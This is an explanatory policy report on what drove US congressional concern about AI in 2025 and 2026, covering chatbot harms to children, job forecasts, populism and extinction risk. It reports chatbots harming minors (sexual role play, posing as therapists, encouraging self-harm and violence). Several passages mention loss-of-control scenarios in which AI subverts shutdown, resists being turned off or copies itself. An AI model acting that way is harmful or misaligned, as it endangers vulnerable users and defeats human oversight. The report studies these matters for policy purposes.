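# What drove concern about AI in the US Congress in 2025: child safety, jobs and populism, or extinction risk

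## Congress and AI in 2025: the setting and the dispute

In 2025 members of the United States Congress from both parties grew more critical of artificial intelligence (AI), while President Donald Trump's administration was removing federal rules on it. Senators and representatives spoke about chatbots that harmed children, about jobs, about the power of the largest technology companies, and in some cases about machines that could escape human control or end human life. Observers disagree about which of these worries drove the criticism. The answer matters to people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe because it affects which arguments they should make to legislators and which allies they should seek.

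### Terms

Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all humans. Catastrophic risk is the wider class of mass-scale harm from AI, including extinction, a biological or nuclear attack carried out with AI's help, and loss of control. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways humans cannot stop or reverse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the scientific evidence, similarly defines it as systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some of the experts it cites think such a scenario could end in human extinction. Others think AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. Loss of control differs from extinction because it need not kill anyone, and extinction could also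 have another cause, such as a pathogen that people designed with AI's help.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them at nearly all such tasks. Many arguments about extinction risk concern superintelligence.

Near-term harms are those already occurring or widely expected soon. In Congress in 2025, this mainly meant job loss and harm to minors from chatbots, especially companion chatbots, which simulate friendship, romance or emotional support.

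Legislators use "loss of control" and "superintelligence" more loosely. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the Senate that September. Its definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" covers a system that subverts its own shutdown, but also one that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators." Read literally, that includes a companion chatbot that flirts with a thirteen-year-old against its maker's policy. The bill defines "artificial superintelligence" as a system that matches human performance across most domains, which is closer to AGI, and has the potential to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human oversight. Its list of "adverse AI incidents" includes damage to healthy labor markets alongside loss of control and weapons. The phrase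 "loss of control" in a bill is therefore weak evidence that its sponsor had extinction in mind. The sponsors of this bill clearly did, since it would also have the Department of Energy help Congress judge whether AI could "pose existential threats to humanity."

### What Congress had heard by 2024

The risk of extinction from AI had already come up in the Senate in May 2023, when the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law opened a series of six hearings titled "Oversight of AI." Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee and Hawley was its senior Republican. At the opening hearing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Blumenthal quoted one of the witnesses, Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, who had once written that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." Blumenthal then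 suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, "which is really my biggest nightmare in the long term." Altman's reply was about jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told the senators what was. Altman then said only that he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world."

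A senator misread a statement about the end of humanity as one about unemployment. Hawley's worries that day were also near-term. CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* (2023) quoted him listing lost jobs, lost privacy and the manipulation of behavior and opinion.

Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale AI risks, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta had signed. The press release, the founding document of the campaign over extinction risk, also called it crucial to address the harms people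 were already suffering from AI.

Blumenthal's message had changed by July 2023. In *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, published by his office, he spoke of "potentially even human extinction," of systems that resist being turned off, and of AI that copies itself. He said he could tell people about cures for diseases and efficiency at work, but the image of a machine out of control held their attention. He still raised job losses, saying, "The dangers are not just extinction, but the loss of jobs." He called for licensing, outside audits and a new agency, and later that year he and Hawley proposed such a licensing plan.

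Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, reviewed all six hearings, some fifteen hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, and grouped passages by theme to identify what the participants took for granted. Three assumptions recurred in industry testimony, and senators adopted them. The first was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman had said that OpenAI's systems could not yet help to cure cancer or solve climate change; Blumenthal later listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses," without that qualification. The second was that AI is inevitable. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle, and Blumenthal said he did not think a proposed pause in AI development would happen. The third, which Leach calls AI nationalism, was that American companies building AI are defending American values against China.

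Leach concludes that these assumptions pushed present harms out of view and made any slowing of the technology look impossible. The quotations support the finding that senators held these assumptions, but they do not establish how common the assumptions were, because Leach presents representative passages and gives no counts. Leach also claims that Blumenthal would not consider regulation to slow AI or limit the companies' power, which is hard to reconcile with the senator's calls for licenses and a new regulator. The finding about inevitability seems the most useful for understanding what came later. A senator in 2023 could believe that AI posed an extinction risk and still aim only to supervise its development, because he thought nobody could stop it.

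Official documents from the following year showed less of this interest. In May 2024 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, issued a bipartisan road map for AI legislation after months of briefings with executives, experts and civil society groups. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* found just one reference to existential risk in the road map and its accompanying material. A few members kept working on the subject. Mitt Romney and three other senators proposed federal oversight of the largest models to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, though Romney doubted that anything would pass that year, since "we move as slow as molasses." In the House, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree who had signed the extinction statement, worked with a colleague on a provision to keep a human in any decision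 to launch a nuclear weapon. This is roughly the baseline for counting converts in 2025, when a handful of legislators already had a serious interest in catastrophic risk and leaders had mentioned it only briefly.

### Washington turns to deregulation

Trump returned to office in January 2025 and immediately repealed Joe Biden's executive order on AI. His replacement order set the goal of American "global AI dominance." In February, Vice President JD Vance warned in a speech that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The administration also renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute, the government's body for evaluating advanced models, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In July, the White House published its AI Action Plan, a program to remove regulations that slow AI development and to speed up data center construction.

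Republicans held majorities in both chambers, and the committee leaders with the most power over AI policy shared the president's aims. Ted Cruz of Texas chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, and his SANDBOX Act would have let AI companies apply for waivers from federal regulations. House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the 2025 budget bill.

R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) illustrates the change by comparing two hearings held almost exactly two years apart. In May 2023, senators discussed licenses, audits and an international regulator. In May 2025, Cruz convened a hearing called "Winning the AI Race," at which he and many colleagues put beating China first. Altman testified at both, asking for regulation at the first and saying at the second that requiring the government's approval before release would be "disastrous." The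 institute concluded that the race with China had become Congress's dominant concern about AI. As a think tank that favors light regulation, it had an interest in that conclusion, and the paper's author had testified at several of that season's hearings. Still, the hearings do show the change in tone. That change makes it harder to explain members' criticism of AI later in the year as mere habit, especially since Republicans who joined in were departing from their own president's line.

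### From a remark to a recorded vote

Some forms of criticism of AI in Congress are stronger evidence of concern than others, and the way a bill moves through Congress helps explain why. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the usual route. Any member may introduce a bill, which then goes to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject. The committee's chair, who always belongs to the majority party, picks the few bills that will receive attention. The committee may hold a hearing, where invited witnesses testify and answer members' questions. If the chair wants the bill to advance, the committee holds a markup, a meeting at which members vote on amendments and then on whether to report the bill to the full chamber.

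Many bills that committees send forward never reach the floor. In the House, the majority leadership largely decides which bills come up. In the Senate, a minority can prolong debate, and ending it usually takes sixty votes. Both chambers must then pass the same text, and the president may veto it.

A bill can stall at any of these points for reasons unrelated to how many members agree with it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill on AI risk, for example, went to the Commerce Committee, where Cruz set the agenda as chair. The lack of a floor vote on a bill in that position mostly reflects the chair's priorities, so it is poor evidence that the other senators were indifferent.

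A remark in a hearing or an interview takes the least effort and commits a member to nothing, and the member can tailor it to the audience or the week's news. Sponsoring a bill takes more work and commitment, because staff have to turn a worry into legal text and the member's name stays on it for opponents and donors to read. Cosponsoring a colleague's bill falls in between, since someone else has done the drafting. The Congressional Research Service's *Sponsorship and Cosponsorship of Senate Bills* notes that people generally understand cosponsorship as a sign of support. *Commitment and Consequences* (Bernhard and Sulkin, 2013) treats it as a pledge that members should rarely break if the bill comes to a vote.

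Members of Congress sometimes vote against bills they have cosponsored. In May 2014 the House passed the USA Freedom Act, a bill on government surveillance, by 303 to 121. *Representation, Competing Principals, and Waffling on Bills in US Legislatures* reports that 76 of its 152 cosponsors voted no. House leaders had rewritten the bill before the vote, and many of those 76 thought the new version was too weak, so their votes did not mean they had stopped caring about surveillance.

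A recorded vote is the strongest of these signs because a member has to take a side on a fixed text and the record lasts. A voice vote leaves no such record. LegBranch's *Honest messengers* found that members vote on bills with no hope of becoming law much as they do when policy is at stake, which suggests that these votes are not just for show.

Votes are good evidence of members' positions on AI but poor evidence of their motives. Two senators can cast the same vote against an AI company's wishes, one because a constituent's child died and the other because of worries about superintelligence. Members give their reasons in speeches, but speeches are the easiest kind of evidence to produce. A sound judgment about motive has to compare the speeches with the votes, and it should give most weight to members whose stated reasons match what they sponsored and how they voted.

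### The dispute

One view is that near-term harms and anti-Big Tech populism account for nearly all of the change. This populism, found on both the right and the left, sets ordinary people against powerful technology companies. Parents could testify in person about how a chatbot had harmed their children, and workers afraid for their jobs could vote. Many members had fought the social media companies for years and could easily make the same complaint about AI. Those who hold this view also point to salience, which is how highly people rank an issue's importance, as distinct from their opinion about it. A voter may tell a pollster that AI could end humanity but never raise it with a senator. They also argue that few members spoke of extinction, and that those who did would have opposed the AI companies anyway.

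The opposing view is that arguments about extinction and loss of control changed what at least some legislators said, sponsored or voted for. Its defenders point to members of both parties who began to talk about superintelligence in specific terms, and to bills with provisions that make little sense as a response to chatbots or layoffs. For example, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill includes an instruction to draw up options for preventing superintelligence, including possible nationalization.

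The two sides disagree partly because they measure different things. People who stress near-term harms tend to look at what share of all congressional concern was about extinction, while people who see real converts tend to look at how much that share had grown since 2024. A dozen new voices would be a large increase from a starting point as low as Schumer's road map, but still a small part of the whole.

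Whether it was wise to combine these concerns is a separate question. Bundling means pressing catastrophic risk alongside near-term harms in one message, coalition or bill. It may have brought the votes and public attention that child safety and jobs already had to a danger that sounded remote. It may also have diverted attention, political capital or space in the bill from catastrophic risk to the more popular issues. The dispute over causes does not settle the question, because if near-term harms did drive nearly everything, that could be a reason to bundle extinction risk with them or a reason to fear that drafters would drop it from the bill.

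Both accounts of 2025 could be partly true, since a legislator can hold several concerns at once. Blumenthal mentioned extinction and job loss in the same sentence in 2023, and in 2025 he and Hawley included both loss of control and labor markets in one definition. For members like these, it is useful to ask which worry was new and whether they would have acted on it without the others.

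## The case that child safety and jobs drove congressional concern

Legislators find it easiest to act on a problem when it has already harmed their constituents, who can describe the harm to a committee and could win in court if the law treated the new product like older ones. In 2025, the parents of children harmed by chatbots fit this description. Workers who feared for their jobs fit it less well, since few could yet prove they had lost jobs to AI. Extinction risk had no victims who could testify and no familiar legal remedy. People who think near-term harms drove Congress therefore start with the parents' testimony and how quickly senators introduced bills after it.

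### Two deaths and a set of rules at Meta

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to companion chatbots on Character.AI, where users chat with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that autumn. She alleged that the chatbots drew him into sexual role play and posed as licensed psychotherapists. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He first used OpenAI's ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it. His parents sued OpenAI that August.

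More families sued. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) counted at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harm from chatbots, many of them involving children. Character.AI settled several in January 2026, including Garcia's.

The same month the Raines sued, Reuters reported that an internal Meta document allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the relevant passages after Reuters asked about them. Hawley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, opened an inquiry into Meta within a day of the report.

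A company facing a lawsuit can argue that its product malfunctioned in a rare case, but the Meta document showed that employees had written down in advance that the behavior was acceptable. To a senator who already thought technology companies put profit ahead of children, this was close to an admission.

The Trump administration also acted, despite its interest in deregulation. Shortly before Hawley's subcommittee met in September, the Federal Trade Commission, then led by the president's appointees, opened an investigation into seven chatbot providers. Tech Policy Press' *Critical Questions for Congress in Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025) reported that the agency demanded details of how the companies built, tested and made money from their systems. Republicans could therefore criticize AI companies on this subject without breaking with the president.

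### The hearing of September 16, 2025

Tech Policy Press described the subcommittee's hearing as the first major one lawmakers had held on chatbot safety. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), lists seven senators present, three Republicans and four Democrats. One of them, Peter Welch of Vermont, was not on the subcommittee. Hawley said he had invited the companies and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, but none of them came.

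The first witness was a mother from East Texas who testified as Jane Doe. She said that within months of downloading Character.AI, her autistic teenage son had stopped eating, begun to cut himself and attacked her when she took his phone. The chatbots had sent him messages describing killing his parents as an understandable response to screen time limits. Doe had limited his screen time, used parental controls and kept him off social media, so the industry's usual advice to parents would not have helped her. Her son was alive but in residential treatment. When she sued, Character.AI pushed the case into private arbitration, citing terms her son had supposedly accepted at fifteen that capped the company's liability at $100. Doe asked Congress to require safety testing and outside certification of AI products before release, and to ensure that families could go to court.

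Garcia compared chatbots to tobacco and to cars without seat belts, and asked lawmakers to make companies put safety and transparency before profit. Matthew Raine, Adam's father, asked OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o, the model his son had used. He said ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times over six months, six times as often as Adam had. He also accused OpenAI of compressing months of safety testing into one week to beat its competitors.

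Two experts then argued that these cases were not isolated. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, cited polling in which three in four teenagers had used AI companians, while only 37 percent of parents knew their children used AI. When his organization tested Meta's chatbot with accounts registered to 14-year-olds, it gave appropriate help in only about one in five conversations with obvious references to suicide. Torney asked for age checks, limits on companion chatbots for minors, liability, mandatory safety testing, and protection for states that wanted their own AI rules. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association wanted a privacy law with strong defaults for minors, a ban on chatbots that pose as therapists, and frequent reminders that the user is talking to a machine.

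The parents were parties to lawsuits, and the companies were not there to dispute what they said. The hearing is therefore better evidence of what moved senators than of how often chatbots cause harm. Richard Durbin of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said that child safety online had united the most conservative and most liberal members of the Judiciary Committee because people had come to tell them about their own families, and a distant issue had suddenly become personal.

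Blumenthal's remarks are more revealing, because he had spoken of human extinction two years earlier. He now compared AI to a toaster and said that a company selling a defective chatbot should be held responsible, as a carmaker is for bad brakes. He mentioned the framework that he and Hawley had drawn up for AI's "whole range of dangers," but told the parents that what they described "demands action on its own as a separate issue." He still had the broader worry, but he judged that the children's cases could support legislation by themselves.

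Some of the language that day would mislead anyone searching transcripts for existential concern. For example, Prinstein called the situation "a crisis for our species," but he meant that children were replacing friendships with chatbots.

Even so, the parents asked for some of the same things as people worried about catastrophic risk. *Age content restrictions could be coming next for AI chatbots*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes growing common ground between advocates for children's online safety and people working on AI safety, and reports that all five witnesses wanted some form of safety testing. Raine complained that competition had cut testing short, as researchers worried about loss of control also do, though his complaint arose from what happened to his son.

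Two days after the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley demanded internal documents on chatbot policy from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap. His office's announcement, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), cited the parents' testimony as the reason.

### The GUARD Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act on October 28, 2025, six weeks after the hearing, with parents beside them. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who joined them, found it alarming that chatbots were contributing to self-harm among young people and said Congress could not wait for more deaths (*Warner Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, 2025, from his office).

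The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), as reported by the Judiciary Committee, includes both the original bill and the committee's replacement text. The original bill proposed two new federal crimes. The first applied to companies that designed, developed or offered a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it risked soliciting minors into sexually explicit conduct. The second covered chatbots that encourage suicide, self-injury or imminent violence. Each carried a fine of up to $100,000.

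The rest of the original bill dealt with access, disclosure and enforcement. It would have required an account to use any AI chatbot, and providers would have had to check each user's age with a government ID or another reliable method, not just a typed birth date. Providers would have had to freeze existing accounts until their owners passed the check, and keep minors off companion chatbots. Chatbots would have had to disclose that they were not human at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes after that, and could not have claimed to be a doctor, lawyer or therapist. The US attorney general could have sued for penalties, state attorneys general could have sought court orders, and state laws at least as protective would have remained in force.

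The committee narrowed the bill and raised its fines to $250,000. It also removed the 30-minute reminders. Only users of AI companions would now need accounts and age checks. To count as a companion, a chatbot must now simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with the user. It must also show persistent signs of affection, engage with the user's emotional disclosures, or present itself as a character or sentient being. The offense about violence now covers only minors, but the committee added homicide to it, which matches part of what Doe had described.

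It is unclear whether the definition of a companion covers the Raine case, because Adam used a general-purpose assistant that nobody had marketed as a friend. The wording on emotional disclosures could probably cover the conversations his father described, but OpenAI would have a reason to argue otherwise. A company might also respond to the definition by making its assistant colder instead of checking ages. The criminal provisions are easier to apply because they cover any chatbot the public can use.

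The committee's most telling change, for the dispute about motives, was to limit the attorney general's power to write rules under the act. No such rule may "address the development, deployment, or general operation of artificial intelligence systems" beyond what the act itself sets out. Somebody evidently worried that a child safety law could be used to regulate AI in general. Whatever led Hawley or Blumenthal to AI policy, every member of the committee supported a text that went beyond protecting minors only by requiring chatbots to tell users of all ages that they are neither human nor licensed professionals.

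A Senate committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on April 30, 2026. Parents whose children had died or harmed themselves watched the vote, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Senator Josh Hawley's office. By May 11, when the bill reached the Senate's calendar, 19 senators had cosponsored it, 13 Democrats and six Republicans. The Republicans included the conservatives Mike Lee of Utah and Tom Cotton of Arkansas.

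Opposition to the GUARD Act came from outside Congress. Civil liberties and privacy groups objected to language they considered too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, argued that a blanket ban ignores the difference between a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old and takes a decision away from parents. It also faulted the bill for leaving state laws in place. None of these critics disputed that chatbots could hurt children, which suggests that this premise had become widely accepted.

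### The AI LEAD Act

At the hearing, Durbin announced a bill that would let people harmed by AI sue the companies that made it, and he and Hawley introduced the bill 13 days later. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), gives as one reason for legislation that "multiple teenagers have tragically died after being exploited by an artificial intelligence chatbot." Durbin was already drafting the bill when the parents testified, so the hearing cannot have caused it, but the deaths clearly shaped the argument for it.

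The bill would classify AI systems as products. This matters because product liability law, which lets a driver sue over faulty brakes, does not clearly apply to software. Blumenthal complained at the hearing that companies defended themselves by calling chatbots a service and claiming First Amendment protection for speech.

Under the bill, a person could win a case against a developer in four ways. The first is to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the system, and that this caused the harm. The claimant would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, but not if the developer's design was manifestly unreasonable. In a case like Adam Raine's, the alternative might be a version of ChatGPT that ended a conversation about suicide and referred the user to a crisis line. The second way is to show that the developer failed to warn users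 of a risk it knew of or should have foreseen. Developers need not warn about obvious dangers, but the bill presumes that a danger is not obvious to anyone under 18. The third is to show that the product did not match an explicit promise made about it. The fourth is strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm from an unreasonably dangerous defect even if it took every possible care.

Companies that deploy someone else's AI would be liable if they substantially modified or intentionally misused it, or if nobody could make the developer pay. Individuals, groups of claimants, and state and federal attorneys general could sue. Claimants would have four years from discovering the harm and its cause, and for minors that period would not start until they turned 18. The bill would also void terms of service that waive a user's rights, dictate where a claim is heard or unreasonably limit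 liability, which would have helped Doe against the arbitration clause and the $100 cap. Claimants could file new suits over harm that occurred before the law passed. States could keep or enact stronger protections.

Durbin argued in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims Against AI*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office, that "opening the courtroom" to victims would force companies to design with safety in mind. He had fought the tobacco industry early in his career, and he told the parents that companies change their conduct once it costs them money.

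The bill applies to much more than the harm to teenagers cited in support of it. It covers nearly any software that makes predictions or decisions, and the harms it covers include property damage, financial loss and death. Its definition of a product's design even includes "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system. An AI agent that shut down a hospital would plainly fall under it. But a lawsuit compensates people after an injury, and the threat of one deters a company only up to the value of its assets. Lawsuits therefore work tolerably for a series of individual tragedies, badly for a catastrophe that could bankrupt the developer many times over, and not at all for extinction, so a senator worried mainly about extinction would be unlikely to start with this bill.

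As of June 2026, BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, showed no action on the bill since its referral to the Judiciary Committee. Welch, Angus King of Maine and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee signed on in March 2026, bringing its sponsors to five, according to PolicyRisk, another tracker. The same committee approved the GUARD Act unanimously that spring. Grieving parents and Hawley backed both bills, but only the stalled bill would have exposed the whole AI industry to private lawsuits.

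### The CHATBOT Act

In 2026 Ted Cruz, whom Hawley would have had to persuade on any broader AI bill, wrote his own chatbot bill with Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* reported that the bill's drafters wanted it to survive First Amendment challenges, which had brought down many state laws on children's online safety. AI companies had seen the text, and committee staff expected to change it.

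Unlike the GUARD Act, which relies on a ban, the bill relies on parents. Companies would have to offer "family accounts" that let parents supervise a child's chatbot use. A teenager would need a parent's consent to open an account, which would start on the most protective settings. Companies would also have to make reasonable efforts to keep chatbots from showing minors obscene material or helping them toward suicide. Cruz added in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* that a company would have to refer a suicidal child to crisis services and, if the child's account was linked to a family account, notify the parents.

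Cruz's committee approved the bill by voice vote on August 5, 2026, and sent it to the full Senate. He had promised parents at a Capitol rally that May that he would advance bills to protect children online, according to The Washington Times (2026). Some of those parents attended the committee's meeting. *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*, from the Senate Commerce Committee, lists supporters ranging from the American Federation of Teachers to Concerned Women for America. The list includes Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also campaign on the dangers of the most advanced AI.

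Cruz is perhaps the best evidence for the view that child safety drove concern independently of broader fears about AI. He wanted to exempt AI companies from federal rules and gave no sign of having adopted any broader fear of the technology. He still wrote a bill regulating chatbots, which he justified as part of helping America "lead the world" in AI. But his example also shows that a vote for such a bill reveals little about a senator's attitude to AI, since someone can support strict rules on children's chatbots and oppose almost every other restriction.

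### Jobs

The most quoted warning about jobs came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. He published no model to support these figures. As an AI executive, he also had an interest in persuading investors that his products could replace expensive workers. But he was inviting politicians to regulate or tax his own business, which is some evidence against a commercial motive.

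Amodei had also signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so he had given Washington two very different warnings. His warning about jobs included a percentage and a date within a senator's next term.

Five months later, the Democratic staff of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions went further in *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025). The report, published under Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who was the committee's senior minority member, estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years, or roughly three in five. The estimate included 89 percent of fast-food workers, 64 percent of accountants and 47 percent of truck drivers.

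To produce the estimate, the staff had ChatGPT judge from federal descriptions of occupations how far AI and automation could take over each one. They then applied its answers to the number of people employed.

This is a poor way to forecast employment. A language model answers such a question by writing a plausible number based on what people have written about the subject, without measuring anything. A different wording or a newer version of the model could produce a different number, and the staff had no record of past predictions to check it against. The approach also infers job losses too readily from the tasks a machine can do. If a machine can do most of what an accountant does, an employer might dismiss the accountant, or might give her more clients because each return now costs less to prepare. The outcome depends on wages, the price of the technology, regulation and demand, and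 ChatGPT had no reliable way to estimate these for hundreds of occupations over a decade. A count of jobs that might disappear also leaves out any new jobs that might be created.

How Sanders used the number matters more here than whether it was accurate. He could have warned about AI without any estimate, and he already favored the remedies he proposed, including a 32-hour work week and a tax on robots. The report shows that he saw job loss as his strongest argument, but not that fear of AI had changed his views about work.

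Hawley and Warner proposed a more modest measure in November 2025. Their AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled. The department would publish the results. In announcing the bill, Hawley cited a possible rise in unemployment to 10 or 20 percent, the range that Amodei had given.

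Good data on layoffs caused by AI would be better than asking ChatGPT, but companies would have to decide for themselves which layoffs to attribute to AI. Firms that want to impress investors might credit AI with cuts they were going to make anyway, and firms afraid of bad publicity might blame something else. The bill would not restrict anything. Senators propose this sort of measure when they are worried about a problem but have not agreed on what to do about it.

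A parent can sue a company over a child's death, but a worker whose employer lawfully replaces him with software usually has no claim against anyone. The possible responses to job losses, such as taxes, shorter hours or a stronger safety net, have divided the parties for generations. Concern about jobs therefore explains much of what members said in 2025 but little of the legislation they could pass.

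### How far the bills moved

None of these bills had become law by September 2026, when NPR reported that there was still no federal law governing AI systems or their developers. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one AI-related statute from this Congress as of early August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a Cruz bill that Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes publishing sexual images of people without their consent a crime, including images made with AI, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them. The one bill that passed therefore addressed a harm with identifiable victims and offered a remedy that was easy to understand, much as the near-term account would predict.

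The House and Senate disagreed about how to protect children, so the slow progress of the other bills is not good evidence that members' concern was shallow. In June 2026 the House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, which would require chatbots to tell minors that they are not human. Republicans had moved it out of committee by 28 votes to 24, with every Democrat opposed, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*. Democrats objected in part because it would preempt state law. Blumenthal and Blackburn attacked it for leaving out a duty of care, which would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to minors. They called the House version "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability," according to Biometric Update's *US Senate panel advances online child safety bill*.

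Members of both parties shared the goal but disagreed over who should enforce it and whether companies could be sued. Few in Congress supported private lawsuits. The AI LEAD Act, which depended on them, stalled. A separate bill from Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, to limit what chatbots do with minors' data lost its private right of action in Cruz's committee, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). The parents had asked for the right to sue, but the senators who praised their courage mostly offered them age checks and parental controls.

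The committee votes are also limited evidence because a unanimous vote does not separate senators who cared deeply about an issue from those who saw no reason to oppose it. Hardly any politician wants to explain a vote against protecting children while the children's parents are watching. The votes show that child safety had become the politically safest reason to regulate AI, but they are weaker evidence of how much any one senator worried about it. They also all took place in 2026, so the only evidence these bills provide for 2025 is their introductions and cosponsorships.

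### An older cause

Congress was worried about children online long before chatbots. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that legislators respond reflexively to every wave of new technology by trying to protect children. Ambrose, who writes for ITIF, considers much of that response misguided, but the history supports her claim that this pattern exists. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act, which is mainly about social media, by 91 to 3 in 2024, but it died in the House. The bill had 75 cosponsors when Cruz's committee approved it again in August 2026. At the chatbot hearing, Blumenthal suggested adding chatbot provisions to it. Hawley opened that hearing by recalling two Meta whistleblowers who had testified the week before about harm to children on the company's platforms. Prinstein reminded senators that he had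 warned them about social media in 2023.

This history supports the near-term account by explaining how senators could act so quickly, since they already had experienced staff, a network of bereaved parents and language from earlier bills. It also weakens that account, because some of the activity in 2025 continued an old campaign against social media companies, and counting all of it as new alarm about AI exaggerates the change. Chatbots did differ from social media in that they wrote harmful messages themselves rather than carrying them between users, so members who had always found it hard to blame a platform for its users' posts no longer had that problem.

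Child safety also does not explain everything the same senators did. The parents' cases are enough to explain the GUARD Act, but not the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the same month as the hearing.

Hawley's own message has varied. On September 30, 2026, after several AI executives had warned that their technology could threaten humanity, he said he did not know whether they were right. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he wanted to hold companies accountable "rather than all of this talk about the end of the world." He said that AI was a product, and that if an AI agent crashed a hospital's emergency room, the people who had made it recklessly should pay. The AI LEAD Act is based on the same argument, which he was now applying to AI systems that had escaped control. He was angriest at the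 executives' safety proposal, answering "no, no, no" to an antitrust exemption that would let their companies cooperate on safety.

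## Hostility to Big Tech and the fight over state AI laws

In 2025 the Senate voted on whether states could continue to regulate AI, but none of the chatbot bills came to a vote. The fight over state laws is the clearest test of which arguments moved members, because almost any worry about AI, whether about children, musicians, workers or the survival of humanity, was a reason to oppose a federal bar on those laws. Many opponents left a record of which reasons they chose.

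### The ten-year ban

States were writing most of the country's AI rules because Congress had passed so few. R Street Institute reported that legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first four months of 2025, most of them in the states. The institute's Adam Thierer had proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2024, according to AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Supporters argued that companies could not follow fifty sets of rules and still beat China.

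In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the president's tax and spending bill. Under the text that IAPP quoted, no state could enforce "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The House passed the bill on May 22 in a party-line vote. That vote is weak evidence of what representatives thought about AI, because the AI provision took up only 450 words of a bill of about 1,000 pages, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and at least one member voted for the bill without knowing the provision was there. That member, the Georgia Republican Marjorie Taylor Greene, said on June 3 that she would not vote for the bill again unless the Senate removed the provision. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, considered the provision vital to national security and suggested that it would stay, as Caldwell (2025) reported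 in *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*.

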